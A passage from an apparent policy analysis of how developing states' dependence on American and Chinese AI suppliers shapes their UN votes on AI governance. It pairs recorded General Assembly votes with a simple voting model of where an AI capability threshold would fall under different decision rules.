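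Developing states are weakest on prior commitment, because hardly any of them has committed itself to an AI threshold. Members of the International Criminal Court could cite a treaty they had ratified, and supporters of the nuclear ban had spent years building a coalition. If a group of developing states agreed on a threshold before a UN vote, each would find it harder to give way, and a supplier would have to pressure all of them at once.

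The pressure a threshold attracts would also depend on how it affects the suppliers. A General Assembly resolution recommending a limit of 10²⁵ operations would not bind either power, and both might ignore it as they ignore the nuclear ban. A treaty that required its members to keep models above the threshold out of their markets would reduce American and Chinese companies' sales even if neither country joined. It would resemble the shipping charge, and its supporters would probably face similar threats.

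Such a treaty could also put client states in the position of NATO members, which stayed out of the nuclear ban because joining would have meant losing their own protection. A government whose tax office ran on a model above the threshold would have reason to vote against the treaty even if its supplier made no threat.

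## How have developing states voted on AI so far?

The General Assembly has voted on the members of an expert panel, on how the UN should discuss AI and on how armed forces should use it, but no UN body has yet voted on a threshold for AI capability. Most developing states voted against the United States on the panel and on military AI, regardless of who supplied their own AI. But those votes would have cost American AI companies little, and the United States had no real chance of winning them.

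### Resolutions without a vote

The UN General Assembly passed its first AI resolutions by consensus. It adopted an American text on safe AI for sustainable development in March 2024 and a Chinese text on AI and development that July. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, also by consensus, according to its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

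These resolutions provide little evidence about pressure, because governments make concessions while negotiating the text. After the August 2025 decision, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on its core priorities, such as capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The developing states had evidently given something up, but it may have been to the United States, to Europe or to one another.

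The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in August but objected strongly to the panel less than six months later, so the consensus did not show what Washington thought. A client state could just as easily have joined a consensus on a text it disliked.

### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the secretary-general's 40 nominees to the AI panel by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

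The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to Newsday (2026), she said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained about how the UN had chosen the members. Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

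The United States stated its view plainly, and governments that buy American AI ignored it. Some had helped set up what it objected to. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on the panel, and El Salvador and Estonia were co-chairing the Dialogue. Costa Rica and El Salvador had both joined Pax Silica by August, so the United States evidently did not hold this against them.

Paraguay is also a Pax Silica member, but its vote may have had little to do with AI, because it often leaves the majority when the United States does. In October 2025, for example, an Assembly committee voted on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and 171 states backed it. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, and Paraguay was one of three states that abstained, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Ukraine abstained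 on the AI panel for a reason unrelated to Washington's complaint. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his links to Russian state institutions.

The vote shows that client states do not always side with a supplier that objects. Neither the UN's account nor Newsday's mentions a threat, however, so the vote does not show how clients would respond to one. The panel also has no power to restrict anyone's models. And some governments had their own reason to vote yes, since their countries have experts on the panel. IISD (2026) lists Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda among those countries.

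### The 72 states that cast no vote

Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted for the panel, two voted against it, two abstained and 72 did not vote. A government that wanted to please Washington without opposing the panel could have stayed away, so the result may make states that depend on American technology look more independent than they are.

Turnout at other votes helps show how unusual this was. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the result of a December 2025 vote on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the result of a vote on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The table also includes an August 2025 vote on the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States,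 a group of former Soviet republics.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Cast no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, August 2025 | 114 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 |
| Scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft on AI governance, in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

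The August vote is the best comparison because it was also on a routine item that would probably have passed by consensus if the United States had not asked for a vote. The item had nothing to do with AI, and 59 states did not vote. If about as many would have missed the February vote whatever its subject, only about 13 of the February absences need another explanation.

More states took part in the weapons votes because delegations knew about them in advance. The disarmament committee put 49 of its 63 proposals to recorded votes that autumn, according to the United Nations, so a small mission had good reason to send someone, and less reason to send someone to approve a list of experts.

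Some of the 72 may also have had no right to vote. A country loses its vote in the Assembly if it owes at least as much as the contributions due from it for the previous two years. At the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit.

This does not rule out that a few client states missed the vote deliberately. The UN's summary lists the states that voted no or abstained but does not distinguish supporters from absentees, so identifying possible cases would require the full roll call.

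### The Russian draft

In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reported 47 abstentions, a figure it took from the UN's press release. That figure is therefore more reliable than the 42 in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian report.

The draft concerned civilian AI and did not propose a limit on it. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and addressed support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a text for countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and companies. It also called for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to Aleshin's (2026) *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную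 Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. Most of this is close to what the G77 has asked for.

Even so, the draft got 38 fewer votes than the panel had. Between the two votes, Washington cut off foreign users of Fable 5, and its new chip rule took effect only days before the November vote. These moves may have made client states more cautious, but other changes between the votes could also explain the drop.

First, Russia sponsored the resolution, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. A government could support every paragraph but not want to be associated with these states, and a government close to Moscow could vote yes without much interest in AI.

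Second, many opponents objected to procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom complained that the text lacked consensus. According to EconoTimes, only the United States objected to how the draft treated technology, saying it favoured particular technologies and approaches.

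Third, the European Union, which had welcomed the panel in February, was now on the same side as the United States. A developing state that abstained in November may have been thinking of its exports to Europe or its European aid rather than its supply of American chips.

A vote in the same committee a year earlier suggests how much these differences matter. Only Argentina joined the United States in opposing a 2025 draft on digital technology for development, and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations (2025). American opposition alone therefore swayed almost no other states on a related subject.

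Paraguay also voted against the Russian draft, but it was probably one of only a few developing states to do so. If the whole EU voted in line with Ireland's speech, its 27 members and the eight other rich countries that spoke or voted against the draft account for 35 of the 57 noes. Eleven more countries, most of them European, had joined the EU's statement on the panel in February. If they also voted with the EU on the draft, only 11 noes remain, including Paraguay's. Most developing states that did not support the draft must then have abstained, which one would also expect of a client under mild pressure.

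### What governments said about their votes

Governments can explain their votes, and these explanations give some evidence of their motives, but a government is unlikely to admit publicly that it feared its AI supplier.

Mexico voted for the Russian draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. So although it shared some of the procedural concern, it voted against the United States, which buys most of Mexico's exports.

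Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. This fits its record of wanting more from the UN's work on AI. In the data discussed earlier, Zambia has Chinese data-centre operators and no American ones, so fear of losing American computing is not an obvious explanation, although the government might still worry about American aid.

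Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Cuba has long opposed the United States on most questions at the UN, so its support for a text calling for this would be almost no evidence that dependence on AI suppliers affects a state's position.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, according to Kommersant. Researchers could learn more from that vote than from the committee vote, because they could see which governments changed their positions in between. Some change is normal. Support for the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command rose from 115 votes in committee to 118 in the full Assembly, and opposition rose from eight to nine. But if a dozen buyers of American chips moved from yes to abstention within a few weeks, while the draft's other supporters still voted yes, the shift would be much harder to attribute to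 Russian sponsorship, which would be the same for both votes.

### AI in nuclear command

The votes closest to actual limits took place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In October 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Military experts have warned that false or corrupted data could mislead such systems and cause a hasty launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* says the resolution urges nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of these weapons, and describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the problem.

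This vote is useful because neither AI supplier supported the text. The United States voted no and China abstained. A country that relied on their AI and feared both would have had good reason to abstain, but 115 states voted yes, nearly all of them developing countries. Eight states voted no and 44 abstained.

Most of the abstentions came from European countries and other American allies, such as Japan and South Korea. Many rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, which also kept them out of the nuclear ban treaty. Defence explains their abstentions better than dependence on American AI does, because many of the states that voted yes also buy American AI.

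Few developing states voted no or abstained. Argentina, Burundi and North Korea voted no. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, abstained, as did Bhutan, Fiji, Mongolia and the Marshall Islands.

Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands all rely on the United States for defence and public money, and none of them supported Mexico's resolution, which the United States opposed. Palau and Micronesia cast no vote on it, although both voted on another nuclear text at the same meeting. Dependence on the United States could explain this, but AI is only a small part of that dependence.

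Four states that sponsored the resolution later moved closer to the United States on AI by joining Pax Silica. El Salvador and Kazakhstan were among the resolution's first sponsors, and Chile and Costa Rica added their names later. The United States seems to have cared more about their place in the AI supply chain than about their votes on nuclear command.

These states would find a vote on a capability threshold harder than the vote on Mexico's resolution, which concerns what nuclear-armed states do with AI. The resolution would not take a model away from a Ghanaian hospital or stop Nvidia from selling a chip in Brazil. The vote was also not close enough to make pressuring these states worthwhile.

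### Autonomous weapons

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The resolution asked governments in existing weapons talks to complete the elements of an international instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka were among the main sponsors.

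A year later, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to little more than further talks. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Developing states had voted in New York for stronger action but could not get it, and their AI suppliers were able to influence the Geneva outcome without changing any of those votes.

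The committee also approved a general resolution on AI in the military domain by 163 votes to five, with five abstentions. Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Pakistan were among its sponsors.

### Thirteen client states

Before the First Committee votes on a whole resolution, any state can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. These votes are helpful because a government may reject one paragraph and accept the rest. The United States, for example, voted for several paragraphs on autonomous weapons but cast the only vote against another.

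The table below uses the votes on two such paragraphs, the twelfth preambular paragraph of the autonomous weapons resolution and the first operative paragraph of the military AI resolution. The United States cast the only vote against each. For nuclear command, the table uses the committee's vote on the whole resolution.

The table covers thirteen states in three groups. In the first four, Richardson and colleagues found Chinese data-centre operators but no American ones. The next four are the developing countries where they found both. The last five are the countries named in the American chip rule of November 2026.

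| State | AI supply | Nuclear command | Autonomous weapons paragraph | Military AI paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States* | | No | No | No |
| *China* | | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Bangladesh | Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ghana | Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senegal | Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zambia | Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | American and Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
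| Kenya | American and Chinese operators | Yes | No vote cast | Yes |
| Namibia | American and Chinese operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | American and Chinese operators | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil | American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
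| Thailand | American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thirteen states cast 36 of a possible 39 votes in favour and none against. The first and last groups voted identically, although the first should have leaned towards China and the last towards the United States if clients followed their suppliers. None of the thirteen voted no or abstained on the scientific panel in February.

Saudi Arabia is the only state in the table that abstained. It took the same position as China on autonomous weapons, but on military AI it matched neither China, which voted yes, nor the United States, which voted no. It may have had military reasons of its own.

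The table is weak evidence for independence, for three reasons. The supply data have the gaps described earlier, and almost every country in the table uses some American chips. The votes also came before Washington cut off Fable 5 and required chip licences for the last five states, so their governments may have felt safer than they do now. Finally, because nearly every state voted yes, the table cannot show which would give way first if a supplier applied pressure. The vote on the Russian draft would be more useful because it split developing states more evenly, but EconoTimes gives the position of only one of the thirteen, Zambia.

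### Absences that are hard to explain

Twenty-six states cast no vote in the First Committee on the text about AI in nuclear command. Eleven of them voted on a different nuclear text at the same meeting, so their delegates were present for at least part of it.

Rwanda, one of the eleven, voted on at least four other nuclear texts that day but not on Mexico's. It has few alternatives to foreign AI and may have been cautious about taking a position on a resolution that neither the United States nor China supported. Or its delegate may have left the room briefly or had no instructions on a subject that was new to the Assembly. Benin and the Republic of the Congo were also among the eleven, while many other African states that are as dependent as Rwanda voted yes.

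On 6 November 2025, the United Arab Emirates cast no vote on at least ten paragraphs of the military AI resolution. At the committee's next meeting, later the same day, it voted for a paragraph on autonomous weapons that the United States alone opposed. It is more likely that the Emirati delegate missed part of the first meeting than that the Emirates was trying to avoid annoying the United States, since that would have given it as much reason to miss the second vote.

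Single absences like these prove little. Chance would be a less convincing explanation if the same few states repeatedly missed votes on AI measures their suppliers opposed, but attended the votes just before and after.

### Who takes part in the negotiations

Pressure may not be the main reason a developing state stays quiet on AI. Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, examined which of the UN's 193 members took an active part in two AI resolutions, the American one of March 2024 and a later one on military AI. A state scored 1 for presenting a resolution, 0.5 for co-sponsoring the draft, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 otherwise. Surasky then separated states with a combined score of at least 0.5 from the rest.

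Surasky trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which group each state belonged to. It used measures of digital development, government quality, trade and membership of international groups, and it was right for 77.6 per cent of states. A random forest, which combines many such trees, was right for 74.1 per cent. The most useful predictors in the forest were digitalisation, online public services, democracy, the rule of law and readiness for AI. Membership of blocs such as the G20 and trade dependence on the United States, China and the European Union were less important.

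A decision tree that used only the three measures of trade dependence classified 62 per cent of states correctly. That may be little better than putting every state in the less active group, which would be right 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of states belonged there. Surasky did find a strong link between trade with the EU and taking part, but countries that trade heavily with the EU also tend to be near it and to have well-resourced governments.

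The results support the complaint that poor countries lack the expertise to take part, rather than the argument that dependence silences them. A ministry with no AI specialists will seldom draft a resolution, whichever country supplies its computing. But the study measures whether governments sponsored resolutions, not what positions they held. A government that co-sponsored the American text to please Washington would count as active, as would one that wanted stricter rules. Trade dependence is also a poor measure of AI dependence.

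A lack of capacity does not always keep a state from taking part, either. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with about 130,000 people, was a sponsor of the resolutions on both autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. Co-sponsoring another government's text takes far less expertise than writing one, and it commits a state to a position before any vote.

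## If clients follow their suppliers, where does the threshold fall?

No UN body has voted on an AI threshold, so nobody can observe how much states' dependence on suppliers would change the outcome. A simple model can illustrate how much dependence it would take to change the threshold and under which voting rules dependence would matter. All of the model's numbers are invented, including the thresholds for the United States and China, because neither country has named one.

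### The model

Each state has a position from 0 to 100, the level of risk it would allow before a limit applies. Lower numbers are stricter. Zero would halt AI development, and 100 means no limit at all. A client state's declared position is:

declared position = (1 − d) × own preference + d × supplier's position

Here d measures how far a client's declared position moves from its own preference toward its supplier's position, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If a client prefers 30 and its supplier's position is 80, the client declares 30 when d is 0, 55 when d is 0.5, and 80 when d is 1. A country can buy all its AI from one supplier and still have a d near 0 if it votes as it likes. Research on aid suggests that the average d is low for ordinary UN votes, but it provides little evidence about the effect of threats to cut off AI.

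The formula resembles the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how groups form opinions, in which each person's opinion is a weighted mix of a starting view and the views of the people around them. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have supported the model for small and medium-sized groups. Governments may behave differently, and a client under pressure may change its public position without changing its view.

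### Why the middle position wins

Nine states vote first, with positions of 40, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Of the two suppliers, the "moderate" one is at 60 and the "lenient" one is at 80.

Under majority rule the limit is 60, the median, or middle, of the nine positions. A proposal of 59 loses by six votes to three, because only the states at 40, 50 and 55 prefer it. A proposal of 61 loses by five to four, because only the four states above 60 prefer it. Proposals further from 60 do no better.

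The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948 (Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*). It holds when the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

Under this rule, a state gains nothing by exaggerating its position. If the state at 40 demanded 0, the median would still be 60. A supplier also gains nothing by pushing a client from 65 to 80. Pressure changes the limit only if it moves a client into or across the middle.

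### Adding ten clients

Ten developing states now join, and all of them prefer 30. Five depend on the moderate supplier and five on the lenient one. With 19 states voting, the median is the tenth position when all the positions are ranked.

| d | Moderate supplier's clients declare | Lenient supplier's clients declare | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 50 | 50 |
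| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The ten clients halve the limit from 60 to 30 if they are free, but leave it at 60 if they are fully dependent. Partial dependence can also cancel their effect. The limit stays at 60, as if they had never joined, whenever d is 0.6 or higher.

If each client is instead either free or fully dependent, seven of the ten must be free before the limit moves. Six free clients and the states at 40, 50 and 55 make nine votes for a limit stricter than 60, one short of a majority. A seventh free client lowers the limit to 55.

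The limit depends on how d is distributed among clients as well as on its average. If all ten clients have a d of 0.2, the limit is 40. If two are fully dependent and the other eight are free, the average is still 0.2, but the limit is 50. A supplier may therefore do better by controlling a few governments completely than by influencing all of them slightly.

The limit also depends on how the clients divide between the suppliers. If six fully dependent clients follow the lenient supplier and four follow the moderate one, the limit rises to 65. If all ten follow the lenient supplier, it rises to 80. Admitting dependent states can thus loosen a limit, even though they all privately want a stricter one.

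These results depend on developing states wanting a strict limit, which is uncertain. If all ten preferred 90, they would loosen the limit to 90 when free and leave it at 60 when fully dependent. If five preferred 30 and five preferred 90, the limit would stay at 60 even if all ten were free. An unchanged limit would therefore not prove that suppliers had influenced any of them.

### When the suppliers change their minds

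If both suppliers move to 40, perhaps after a serious accident, the median among the original nine states falls only from 60 to 55. With ten fully dependent clients, it falls four times as far, from 60 to 40, because the clients move with their suppliers.

Dependence spreads the suppliers' preference, whether strict or loose. If both suppliers move to 80, the nine-state limit rises to 65, but the limit with ten fully dependent clients rises to 80.

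This requires both suppliers to move. If only one moves to 40, the limit stays at 60, with or without the clients. A campaigner who wants a strict limit and believes clients are highly dependent therefore has reason to concentrate on an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. They expect an American and Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states through its influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

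The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even a modest government data centre in a client state could exceed that threshold. The council that governs the treaty would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto a lasting change to the threshold. Other states, including clients, could join its discussions by invitation, but they would have no vote on a limit much stricter than any government has proposed.

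### Consensus and two-thirds majorities

This comparison of voting rules starts with no limit, then tightens the limit one point at a time. Each state votes for another step until the limit reaches that state's declared position. The tightening stops when the next step doesn't get enough votes.

| Rule | Nine states | With ten free clients | With ten half-dependent clients | With ten fully dependent clients |
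|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Two thirds | 65 | 55 | 55 | 75 |
| Consensus | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Under consensus, the lenient supplier stops the tightening at 80, so the clients' votes do not matter. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise conclude that if several major states had to approve each new AI rule, the most risk-tolerant of them would largely determine how much risk the system allowed.

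The consensus rule helps to explain why the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced so little. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries leading the push for one. But all 128 parties had to agree, and Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Because a single objection could block agreement, more votes from developing states would not have helped.

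Consensus favours states that want lenient limits only because no limit applies if states fail to agree. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with built-in hardware that enforces agreed rules. The rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock down unless the approving states renewed them. A veto would then stop AI rather than leave it unregulated.

In the model, this means starting at 0 and loosening the limit one point at a time by consensus. The nine states would stop at 40, the strictest state's position. A single free client would hold the limit at 30, so a supplier would have to control all ten. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one veto as a bloc. The veto would be worth having under this kind of default. They also warn that a state could threaten a lockdown to demand excessive concessions, and suggest letting a majority extend the old rules.

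Clients' votes matter under a two-thirds rule, but dependence can make those votes raise the limit instead of lowering it. With 19 states, each step needs 13 votes. Ten free clients lower the limit from 65 to 55, whereas ten fully dependent ones raise it to 75 because the lenient supplier's five clients help block further steps. Even four such clients are enough to raise it above 65.

### A treaty that binds only its members

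Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a supplier can avoid a treaty's limit by not joining. Suppose each state joins only if the limit is no stricter than its declared position. Ten free clients could write a limit of 30 into a treaty, but no other state would join. If the limit were 60, five more states would join, including the moderate supplier. The lenient supplier would join only if the limit were raised to 80.

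The clients' votes therefore help determine the treaty's terms, but not whether it restricts the states that build the most capable models. With the threshold at 60, full dependence would reduce the membership from 15 to 10 because the lenient supplier's clients would stay out. Either way, the treaty would bind the moderate supplier but not the lenient one.

### A text the suppliers draft

The median result assumes that any state can propose an alternative. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies what happens when one group controls the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. In Oregon, one of the paper's examples, if voters rejected a school board's budget, the schools got a sum based largely on spending in 1916. The worse this fallback was for voters, the larger the budget a board could get them to accept.

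An AI limit could work the same way. The two suppliers agree on 70 and put it to a vote, with no limit (100) as the alternative. All 19 states' preferred limits are closer to 70 than to 100, so it passes unanimously, even if the ten clients vote freely and prefer 30. The clients had enough votes to set a lower limit, but the suppliers didn't put one to a vote.

If a limit of 60 were already in force, the same proposal would fail, because the free clients and five of the original states would rather keep 60. Developing states could therefore benefit from an imperfect early limit, as it would give them a better fallback if they rejected a later proposal. They could also insist on the right to amend the draft, which would let a free majority change 70 to 30.

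Rejecting a weak text and waiting for a better one may not help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can keep making proposals gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting point and even if voters look ahead. The result applies when voters decide several issues together, such as how to divide money and where to set a limit, rather than a single number.

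### If the states that build AI refuse to comply

Even if ten clients were free and a majority voted for 30, that would not make a laboratory in California or Beijing stop training a model. The suppliers are also unlikely to accept a majority rule that could bind them. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules, so that other states cannot combine against them, for instance to force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

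The usual reply is that a vote can still affect norms and access to markets. A limit that most governments have endorsed gives legislators, investors and employees in the supplier states a standard to cite, and a company that exceeds it may have to explain why. This influence works slowly, and the states with the most at stake can ignore it for years, as they have with the nuclear ban treaty.

Closing markets puts more direct pressure on companies. Keeping its models below the limit might cost a developer $2 billion, for example. If the ten clients refuse to buy any model above the limit, the developer loses only $500 million in sales and has little reason to comply. If the European Union joins them and takes away another $3 billion, complying becomes cheaper than losing the sales. The clients could not have changed the developer's decision alone, but their votes would matter as part of a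 larger market.

Dependence weakens this threat even when the vote was free, because a client that relies on a banned model might have to grant exceptions. Suppliers can also use access as leverage. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, states that stayed out would lose access to AI chips that needed supervision.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each client responds only to its supplier. But if seven of the ten clients must defy their suppliers to move the limit, six that did so would risk punishment without changing it. Each therefore has reason to wait until it is sure of the others. A pact could solve that problem, but a pact of exactly seven would be fragile, since a supplier could restore the limit of 60 by winning back one member. If all ten joined, the suppliers would have to win back four.

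If the ten clients prefer 30 but five of them abstain, the limit is 55. If those five voted with the suppliers instead, the limit would be 60, which is only slightly better for the suppliers.

If a vote combines a limit with money or access to AI, Black's median voter theorem no longer applies, and there may be no stable winner. The table shows three groups of equal size choosing among a strict limit, a loose limit with a fund for poorer countries, and no deal.

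| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious states | Strict limit | Loose limit with fund | No deal |
| States that want access | Loose limit with fund | No deal | Strict limit |
| States that would pay | No deal | Strict limit | Loose limit with fund |

The strict limit beats the fund by two groups to one, the fund beats no deal, and no deal beats the strict limit. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. A chair who wanted no deal could first hold the vote between the strict limit and the fund, then put the winner, the strict limit, against no deal.

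A larger required majority can prevent such cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite. A two-thirds rule is above that level, but it is unknown whether governments' views on AI meet the paper's conditions.

The choice of scale affects the results for partly dependent clients, but not for free or fully dependent ones. A client halfway between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations would declare 10²⁶ if it averaged the exponents, but about 5 × 10²⁶ if it averaged the operations.

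Governments may change their minds as they negotiate. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models negotiators who discuss an issue, vote and then discuss it again. In one example, one of five negotiators starts at 1 and the other four at 0. If all five keep compromising, they eventually agree on 0.2. But if any negotiator too far from the result of the last vote refuses to compromise in the next round, the group ends up at about 0.71, much closer to the negotiator who started at 1.

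The example is theoretical, but a supplier that refused to move after losing a vote might likewise draw other states towards its position, even if none of them depended on it. A few free clients could try the same by refusing to move from 30.
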